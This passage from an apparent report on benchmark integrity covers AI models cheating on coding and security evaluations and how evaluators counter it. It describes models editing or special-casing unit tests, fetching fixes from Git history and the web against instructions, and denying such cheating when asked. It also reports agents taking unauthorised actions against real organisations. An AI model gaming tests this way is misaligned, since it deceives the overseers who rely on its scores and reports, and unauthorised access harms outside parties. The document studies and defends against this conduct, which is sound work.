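Successful look-ups were too rare to change a score much. The two cases raised o3's score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.4 points. Attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI checked the Cybench logs of 14 models for guessing and found that all of them had tried to guess at least one flag. Some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Models also edited the unit tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't raise their scores because the scoring program restores the original tests first.

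More recent models still try to cheat. AISI reported in 2026 that every model it checked had done so in its security tests, often by searching the internet for solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit to what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half of the time.

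### Fixes left in the repository

A model can sometimes find the solution without going online. Programmers usually manage a project with Git, a program that records each change as a "commit". The files and this record together form a repository. Suppose a programmer fixed a bug on 10 March 2020 and a benchmark designer copied the repository in 2023. The designer sets the files back to 9 March 2020, but the record may still contain every commit up to 2023. A model can list the commits with one command, find the one that mentions the bug, and print the fix with a second command.

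Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that models were looking at later commits in the repository history. CAISI then searched its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later commits, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history from the task files and made further repairs in early 2026.

The same gap remained in related benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) used 300 tasks in programming languages other than Python and found that its set-up removed later commits only from Python projects. It tested eight models before and after correcting this. No model's score rose, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.

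Evaluators can stop models from seeing later commits without taking Git away. Superconductor, a software company, removed only the commits made after each task's starting point, so models could still study older changes and record their own. This suits the skill being tested, because programmers often search earlier commits to find out when a bug appeared but never have access to future ones.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) uses a blunter rule, forbidding the two Git commands that display past changes. If the harness can't block them, any successful run that used either one counts as a failure, even if the model looked only at old commits and wrote the fix itself.

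### Shortcuts that survived the clean-up

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin of Poolside, a company that develops coding models, describe what happened after one such repair. Over a weekend of training, one of the company's models improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Its score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the public leaderboard, but the model had been finding the fixes in the repositories' history.

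After the team removed the later commits, models turned to GitHub. Blocking GitHub worked fairly well for the SWE-bench family, but the team's own software needed the site to install packages and run the grader. GitHub also had legitimate uses for models, such as reading the code of a library the project depended on. When GitHub was blocked, models looked for solutions in web archives, package collections and Bitbucket, another code-sharing site, though some of these attempts failed.

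In one case the team could not say whether a model had cheated. The task involved path tracing, a method of drawing realistic images. The model found a small path-tracing program on its author's website and used it for ideas but did not copy it. Adams and colleagues point out that recognising a similar, solved problem is an important engineering skill.

Benchmark design alone can't stop models with network access from finding solutions to public bugs, because the fixes are online. It is less clear whether the same is true of private tasks.

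### What the look-ups were worth

CAISI's low rates no longer describe the newest models. Jain measured the effect for Cursor, an AI coding software company, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI reviewer read 731 SWE-bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and judged that the model had retrieved the fix, rather than working it out, in 63% of the successful runs.

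Jain then ran the benchmark in a stricter harness that replaced the repository's history with a single commit and blocked the internet, except for sites that distribute packages. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. These drops are the combined effect of both changes, so they can't be attributed entirely to the loss of internet access.

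Many of the look-ups were unnecessary. Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's 87.1% score, or about 55 points. If all 14.1 points it lost came from those tasks, it could solve about three quarters of them without the answer. In the simple model above, shortcuts let Opus pass about 52% of the tasks it would otherwise have missed (14.1 out of 27), and let Composer pass 45% (20.7 out of 46). Composer gained more points because it would have missed more tasks without shortcuts.

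A stricter harness could also lower scores by removing legitimate help. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, which suggests that these tasks rarely require the internet. A model that relies more on online documentation might lose more points.

The ranking changed too. Jain reports these scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, with each model at the highest effort setting he tested.

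| Model | Ordinary harness (%) | Strict harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 rises from last place to third, and Composer drops from third to last. Cursor promotes a private benchmark, so it has some interest in showing that public ones are flawed, but the result also hurt its own model, Composer. The figures may be higher than for current versions of the tests, because Cursor used task files from before SWE-bench's repair. They also depend on the prompt, since models tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

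How much a model appears to benefit from repository history can depend on the set-up. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve found about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's passes on SWE-bench Pro came from fixes in the Git history. Yet the model's score hardly changed in Cursor's strict harness. It may have been able to solve those tasks without the history, or may have looked at the history less under Cursor's prompt.

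In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), the Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 runs with internet access, while DeepSeek and Qwen models did so in 312 of 439. The DeepSeek and Qwen runs that retrieved the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for runs that never used the network. The 25-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much the look-ups helped, because the models chose when to search and may have searched on different kinds of task. The researchers discarded all of these scores.

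Unlike some other studies, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found no cheating in a manual check of coding agents that had web access on SWE-bench. Less than 1% of the agents' tool calls involved the web. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a cheating rate measured with one group of models and prompts will apply to another.

### Cutting off the network

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its coding tests now run fully offline, while models in security tests can install packages and visit an allowlist of sites. CAISI based these rules on what models had used the internet for, which was most often installing packages. In security tests, models also read documentation and used FactorDB, a database of the factors of large numbers, to break codes, as a human competitor would.

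If a test runs offline, the evaluator has to install in advance everything a task may require. Allowing access to package sites is easier, but a model could then install a newer version of the library, as o3 did. The evaluator could prevent this by providing only the versions that existed before the repair.

Blocking internet access also removes information that is part of some tasks. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that bug reports may link to images or discussions that a model can't open offline. The researchers still banned web access because they considered leaks the greater risk. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, also bans web access. In an earlier version, 31% of runs retrieved the original change from GitHub, even though the researchers had hidden the project's identity. Another 6% copied from other agents'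 earlier work, because the agents shared a computer. Blocking the internet would not have prevented that copying, so each run now gets a fresh environment.

Besides keeping scores valid, restricting internet access can protect people and systems outside the test. In 2026 several organisations found that models in security tests had reached real outside systems. Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access. Fortune (2026) reported another incident, in which OpenAI's models inferred that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test they were taking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, though AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it now requires evaluators to justify such access each time.

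### Rules in the prompt

Evaluators can also leave the network on and tell models what they may use it for. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) allows models to install missing packages and connect to services a task requires, but not to look up information online. If a task description contains a link to a bug report, the model must not open it.

Such a rule can easily be too broad. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench limited models to the information, files and machines it had provided, and forbade them to look up public exploits or "additional vulnerability details on the internet". A model could interpret this as a ban on downloading the source code of the program it was attacking. But human security researchers often study source code, and CAISI considered this a legitimate method. A model that interpreted the rule strictly would have given up a useful technique that other models could still use,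 so the rule could have distorted the comparison between them.

The new rule explicitly allows models to download and inspect the source code but still forbids them to look up detailed analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. Under a second rule, a model must use the specified vulnerability, and disabling the server in some other way counts as a failure. The clearer instructions also led the AI reviewers to raise fewer false alarms.

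Models don't always obey instructions not to look up solutions. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to SWE-bench Pro prompts forbidding solutions from the web or from elsewhere in the repository. A version of their model that was particularly prone to cheating then cheated less, but did not stop. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also relied on the prompt at first, but blocked the network after so many models fetched the fix.

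CAISI therefore recommends checking transcripts and discarding runs that break the rules. If a violation is common, the scoring can include an AI judge that fails such runs automatically. These checks make a written rule fairer, because models no longer gain by ignoring it. But they work only if the reviewer recognises the violation.

Benchmark designers could avoid some of this trouble by stating what access they intend models to have. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned from others' published transcripts that they ran it without, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow it.

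### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Reading transcripts to decide whether a model cheated takes judgement. *ImpossibleBench*, by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, avoids the need for this judgement by making cheating the only way to pass. For example, if a task asked for a function that recognises prime numbers and a unit test checked that it accepts 7, the researchers would change the test to require the function to reject 7. They tell the model to follow the written description and not to alter the tests. A model that follows these instructions will fail, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats.

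The researchers made two versions of each task, one that changed a single expected answer and one that kept the original unit test and added a contradictory copy. They discarded any task based on SWE-bench in which the official fix or an empty answer still passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with a contradiction. Claude models mostly edited the unit tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the output needed to pass, or redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed answer.

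Stricter prompts could greatly reduce cheating. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and report any faulty test. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told models to follow the description and "pass all tests", so some of what the researchers counted as cheating was an attempt to obey conflicting instructions. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

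When the researchers hid the unit tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored honest performance. It stopped the Claude models' most common trick, but it did not stop models from writing code that recognised a test and gave it special treatment.

These rates show what models do when they can't pass honestly, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate how much cheating inflates an ordinary score. But because every pass is known to be a cheat, the transcripts are useful for checking AI reviewers. Reviewers caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. CAISI's reviewers had more information, including the intended solutions, but these results are a good reason to treat CAISI's counts as minimums.

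### Better graders and replacement tests

*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes a redesign of parts of the test that left the models' tools unchanged. Some tasks require a model to make a vulnerable website send a request to a forbidden server. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed one of these by contacting the server itself. The server now accepts requests only from the website, and success rates on the three affected tasks have fallen by up to 10%.

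Nine other tasks involve inserting a command into a website's database. The old grader looked for a "sleep" command in the database's log, but the log could include commands that never ran. Models now have to extract a particular piece of data, which requires the command to run. Success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Changes like these work even if a model ignores instructions and nobody reads the transcripts.

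In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. All of the leading models it had tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, so they had seen those tasks in training. Neither an offline environment nor a cleaner repository could solve this problem. Given a fragment of a Django bug report, GPT-5.2 wrote out the two-line fix from memory.

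Many of the unit tests were also unfair. Engineers examined 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task required a function named "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned. A model could write a correct fix and still fail because it had chosen another name.

These faults make leaked fixes more useful. A model that copies the official fix also copies the required name, so it passes a task that a programmer who hadn't seen the fix would probably fail. This can inflate scores more than the simple model predicts.

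OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some unit tests reject correct repairs, and others accept incomplete ones. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but these faults make it hard to tell how much of that rise came from better programming.

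No single test has taken its place. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that leading models' scores spanned 70 points on Datacurve's DeepSWE, compared with about 30 on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. Its SWE-bench Pro score may have been inflated, but the gap could also mean that DeepSWE's tasks are harder. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. Jain prefers tasks from private repositories, so that models can use the web as they would at work without finding the fix.

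The tasks in *BeyondSWE* (2026) require information from outside the repository, whereas most coding benchmarks assume that the repository contains nearly everything a programmer needs. The paper also introduces a search-equipped agent to study when searching helps. Blocking internet access would leave some of the intended skill untested, so evaluators have to keep the solutions out of reach in some other way.

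## Extended search on the first ARC puzzles

Keeping a test's answers secret does not protect it if a computer can find them by trial and error. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of visual puzzles the AI researcher François Chollet released in 2019. He kept 100 of them private for contests in which programs run without internet access, so contestants could not look up the solutions. But some contestants could substitute a lot of computation for the skill Chollet wanted to measure.

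### Learning a rule from a few examples

Each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, begins with a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The same unstated rule, such as "coloured objects fall to the bottom", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which can be as large as 30 × 30 cells. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

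*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says the first ARC puzzles are meant to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on experience or special training. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule, and none requires language or facts about the world. Solvers need only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

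### Trying every program

A computer can solve some of these puzzles by brute-force search. A programmer first writes a library of grid operations. Suppose there are four: mirror the grid left to right, flip it upside down, turn it a quarter-turn clockwise, and drop every coloured cell to the bottom of its column. The search tries each operation alone, then every sequence of two, then every sequence of three, and keeps the programs that turn each example's first grid into its second. Here are two examples, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

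```
Example 1              Example 2

2 0 0      0 0 0       3 0 0      0 0 0
0 1 0  ->  0 0 0       0 0 0  ->  0 0 3
0 0 0      0 1 2       3 0 0      0 0 3
```

No single operation solves the first example. Three of the 16 two-step programs do: mirror then drop, drop then mirror, and turn then drop. The second example rules out turn then drop, which would put the two 3s at opposite ends of the bottom row. The other two programs always give the same result, so the computer can apply either one to the test grid.

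The number of programs grows quickly with their length, especially if the library is large.

| Steps in the program | Programs with 4 operations | Programs with 100 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 1 million |
| 4 | 256 | 100 million |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1 trillion |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10 quadrillion |

With 100 operations to choose from and a million programs tested per second, testing all the four-step programs takes under two minutes, the six-step programs 12 days, and the eight-step programs more than 300 years. Programmers can save time by skipping duplicates, such as programs that mirror a grid twice in a row, but brute force still works best on simple rules.

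The computer can solve a puzzle without analyzing it, just as a script can solve a contest problem by trying every possible answer. Much of the insight comes from the programmer, who has studied the published puzzles and chosen operations that are likely to help.

### How many puzzles search could solve

In the first ARC contest, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching over a library of handwritten operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that this approach dominated for the next three years.

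The winner's score understates how vulnerable the test was. When Chollet and colleagues combined the results of all the entries, they found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team, mostly with variations of brute-force search. In the simple model above, *p*, the share of questions with a shortcut, could therefore have been almost a half. This estimate is rough. Some successes may have come from luck, given that there were 913 teams, or from other methods, but search on faster computers could also have solved more puzzles.

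Language models caught up in 2024. The winning team that year scored 53.5% with a model that it trained further on each puzzle's examples during the test. Shortly afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on another hidden set, at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle. It scored 88% with far more computation, which raised the cost a hundredfold, to about $20,000 per puzzle.

More computation did not help everyone as much. ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that now runs the contests, also kept a leaderboard for entries with 1,000 times the contest's computing budget and access to the largest language models. The foundation was surprised that scores there rose at about the same rate as in the contest.

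### Harder puzzles and a limit on computation

The designers responded by both changing the test and restricting the enhancement. In March 2025 they released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the same format. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, they removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that anyone had solved in the 2020 contest. They also wrote puzzles that combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into the matching hole. In another, the solver has to stack each shape on the left or the right depending on the colour of its outline.

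Combining rules is an effective defence against brute force. With the library of 100 operations, a computer can find a three-step rule by trying a million programs. If a puzzle requires two such rules, the computer may have to try a trillion.

The winning program from 2020 scored 17% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 1.6% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the designers regard any score below 5% as noise. But scores also fell for the released version of o3, from 53% to 3%, and for the 2024 contest winner, from 56% to 2.5%. The new puzzles were therefore harder in general, so we can't infer from the drops how much of the old scores came from shortcuts.

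The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were harder for people too. Volunteers took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete a puzzle and solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. ARC Prize gives the human score as 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calls this misleading and argues for a figure of about 53%.

Search without a language model has also improved since then. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It takes 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. The program uses patterns in the grids to decide what to try, so it is not brute force, but its success shows that search can still score points on the redesigned test.

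The contest restricts computation directly. In 2025 each entry had 12 hours to solve 240 puzzles on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors, with no internet access. That is an average of three minutes per puzzle, close to the time people took.

Commercial models run on their developers' own hardware, so ARC Prize can't give them the same limit. Instead, its leaderboard shows the cost per puzzle next to the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, or about $83 per puzzle on a set of 120.

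### Whether cost belongs in the score

ARC Prize argues that brute force could solve any of the puzzles given unlimited time and resources, but that this would not be true intelligence, which includes finding the solution efficiently. If that is right, a limit on computation belongs in a test of intelligence, much as a time limit belongs in a test for a job that requires quick calculation.

But cost per puzzle also depends on prices. If a company halves its prices, its model will look twice as efficient even though the model hasn't changed. ARC Prize has had to estimate some costs from the price of a different model. The human figures have a similar problem. Volunteers received $115–150 for a 90-minute session, or roughly $4.40–5.80 per attempted grid, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. These payments were the cost of bringing people to a conference room in San Diego, and are a poor measure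 of how efficiently they think.

Cost per puzzle also excludes preparation. The 2025 winning team used many artificial puzzles to improve its model before the contest, and its reported cost of $0.20 per puzzle covers only the test. A limit on spending during the test encourages developers to do more of the work beforehand.

Chollet's idea of efficiency was more about experience than money. Beger, Yi and Mitchell summarise it in *PotARCin* (2026) as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. Every ARC solver gets the same few examples, however much its computation costs.

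Giving all entries the same hardware avoids the problem with prices, but then the contest partly measures how well people can fit a model onto that hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes compressing a model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) for the 2026 contest by removing parts of it and storing much of the rest with three bits per number. Such compression is useful engineering, but it has little to do with learning a rule from examples.

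Cost figures are still worth publishing, because without them o3-preview's 88% would look like a modest improvement on its 76%. If the cost appears next to the score, readers can allow for a price cut, whereas a strict cost limit excludes any result that exceeds it.

### How long ARC-AGI-2 lasted

ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can see the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, so those puzzles pass through other companies' servers and may leak. ARC Prize keeps the private set for the final contest scores.

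The table combines scores from ARC Prize's model comparison, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Semi-private | 8.6 | $1.93 |
| November 2025 | Contest winner | Private | 24.0 | $0.20 |
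| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31 | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Semi-private | 54 | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Semi-private | 54.2 | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private | 84.6 | $13.62 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Imbue's software | Public | 95.1 | $8.71 |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | Private | 91.25 | Within contest limits |

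Scores on the public puzzles are not comparable with scores on the other two sets. ARC Prize matched the three sets so closely that it expects a system's scores on them to differ by less than one point, unless the system has adapted to particular puzzles. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extra software, scored 88.1% on the public set, while the website AI Stats lists it at 77.1%, apparently for hidden puzzles. Different settings may explain part of the gap, but the model may also have seen the public puzzles in training.

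The designers had started work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. Commercial models reached roughly 85%, the contest's target, about 11 months after its release, while contest entries took about 20 months. Four teams passed the target in the results announced on 4 December 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. The contest's limit on computation therefore kept the puzzles challenging for about nine months longer.

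In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the target accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still required fundamental science and new ideas. Contestants reached the target within the contest's limits before the year ended. Frieder, whose entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, credits many complementary design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough. This suggests that efficiency was also largely an engineering problem, although this may not be true of the winning entry.

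ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had already said that 2026 would be the contest's last year with these puzzles. The foundation had moved on to an interactive test, ARC-AGI-3, and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

### Finding the rule or searching better

The systems that beat ARC-AGI-2 seem to have done both, with some help from having seen similar puzzles. Poetiq and Imbue both have a language model write a program for each puzzle, run it on the examples and correct its mistakes. Imbue's software keeps a collection of programs, usually picks one of the better ones and has the model change it. A brute-force search may test millions of programs, but Imbue's software stops after at most 16 rounds, so the model must already have a good idea of what the rule might be.

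Imbue tried the same method with three models on the public puzzles. The last column shows how many of its missed puzzles each model solved when the search was added, minus any it solved only without the search.

| Model | Alone (%) | With search (%) | Net share of misses recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1 | 34.0 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0 | 61.4 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1 | 95.1 | 59 |

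The search recovered a larger share of the misses with better models, so it seems to build on a model's ability rather than replace it. A shortcut that required no skill from the model should have recovered about the same share each time. Another possibility is that the strongest model's few misses were mostly slips that a second attempt would fix.

A program can fit all the examples without capturing the rule. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, every example has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left, but one test grid has a yellow line and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red would fit every example but fail on these test grids. Imbue therefore gives a small bonus to programs that are simple or look likely to work on the test grids.

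Familiarity with ARC is harder to rule out. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, but could not measure how much this helped. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers with other symbols, which leaves the rules unchanged, and GPT-5.2's scores fell substantially on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

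The same researchers also asked models to state their rules on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least common colours, sorted them by code number and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules.

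Access to Python hardly changed o3's score on these puzzles when it received the grids as numbers (77.1% without Python and 75.6% with it). When it received them as images, Python raised its score from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grids. With images, Python seems to have helped o3 read the puzzles rather than given it a shortcut to solving them.

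The later *PotARCin* study tests whether a model can use a puzzle's rule in other ways. Beger and colleagues took 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and gave five models five new tasks for each: write the rule as a program, recognise valid examples, create a new one, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on the original puzzles, but Gemini passed all five tasks for 58% of the puzzles and Claude for 38%. On 50 newly written puzzles, no model passed all five tasks for more than 8%.

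Even a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the five tasks would pass them all only 59% of the time. The researchers also ran most models with little reasoning effort. They did not give people the five tasks, so it is unclear how often a person who has solved a puzzle would pass them all.

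## Memory and custom software on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize moved from puzzles to games. Its new test, ARC-AGI-3, gives no examples to study, so a player has to learn each game by playing it, sometimes over hundreds of moves. Doing well depends on remembering what happened earlier. How much an AI model can remember depends partly on its harness. Within six months, a dispute over ARC Prize's own harness had changed how the foundation reports scores.

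### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. In one game, rewinding time creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan routes so that the ghosts hold switches open. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine ideas from earlier levels.

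ARC Prize made 135 games, 25 of which anyone can play. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its contest.

The scoring rule is meant to defeat the brute-force search that worked on ARC-AGI-1. Ten people tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize sets the baseline, *h*, to the median number of actions used by the people who finished. A model that finishes in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², up to 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model uses 100, it scores 1%.

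Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a model finishes the first three levels of a six-level game, using twice as many actions as the baseline. Those levels carry 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 of the game's 21 units of weight, and the model gets a quarter of the credit for them, so it scores about 7% on the game.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason, run code or use other tools between moves without lowering its score. A program that tries a thousand moves in the real game will score almost nothing, but it can try them in its own copy of the game without losing points.

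### Why the leaderboard excluded harnesses

At first, ARC Prize tested every model on its official leaderboard with the same short prompt and without tools or a specially designed harness. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the test, explains why. People who know the public games can build strategies for them into a harness. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. A harness can also contain general advice about how to play ARC games. The score then partly measures the insight of the people who wrote the harness, just as ARC-AGI-1 scores partly measured the insight of the people who chose the operations to search over.

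In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argues that ordinary people can solve the games without instructions or tools, so a general intelligence shouldn't need handmade help either.

ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on another game, BP35, with or without the harness. The Decoder described TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize concluded that gains on games the builders had seen do not carry over to new ones.

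However, the three games the researchers had worked on were LS20, FT09 and VC33. If the researchers had not seen TR87 either, the harness helped greatly on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another, which is weaker evidence for excluding harnesses.

Later results also suggest that harnesses can help on new games. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer harness from the Duke team. With Claude Fable 5, it averaged 97.4% on the 25 public games when the researchers kept the better of up to two runs. Since no game can score above 100%, the score on every game, including BP35, must have been at least 35%. But Fable 5 is a stronger model than Opus 4.6, and it came out after the public games did, so they may have been in its training data.

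The contest is a better test because entrants can design their own harnesses but can't see the hidden games. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56%. Frieder's entry, which saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. A harness can therefore work on games its builders have never seen. ARC Prize's other objection still applies, because people designed these harnesses specifically for this kind of game.

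### What the official harness discarded

At launch, no leading model scored above 0.5% on the semi-private games, but in July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Many people took such scores as a measure of the models' reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three recurring errors that explained why both scored below 1%. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% "scandalous".

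Bigio and Sanders gave another explanation in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize had excluded specially designed harnesses, but it still needed software to show the model each board and carry out its moves. This basic harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them.

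The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see no more than about 42 boards.

Suppose a model works out on move 10 that red blocks slide only when the player stands on a yellow cell, and plans the next five moves accordingly. On move 11 it can see which key it pressed and how the board changed, but it has to work out the rule and the plan again unless it wrote them in its reply. By move 60 it may also have lost access to the boards that revealed the rule.

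OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and replace old history with a summary, a step the company calls compaction. When Bigio and Sanders turned on both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as many output tokens. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings. It also had an interest in showing that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested.

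Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate them using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The model scored 63 points lower with ARC Prize's harness than with one that had the provider's memory features. ARC Prize's harness invites the model to include notes for later use in its replies. When this invitation was kept, summarising old history closed 86% of the gap, even though the model's private reasoning was still lost after each move. Without the invitation, summaries closed only 43%, and adding retained reasoning closed the rest. Written notes and retained reasoning therefore seem to provide much of the same benefit. These percentages are rough, because Lencevicius counted only one run of each set-up on each game.

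He also tested when lost history matters, using short artificial tasks in which a model sees a fact early and must later pick it from ten options. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, was right all 200 times with the full history, and all 200 times when the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again. When the model could not look it up, it was right only 15 times, about what guessing would achieve.

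ARC-AGI-3 falls somewhere between these two cases. A model that has lost a rule can often rediscover it by experimenting, but each experiment uses actions and lowers its score.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

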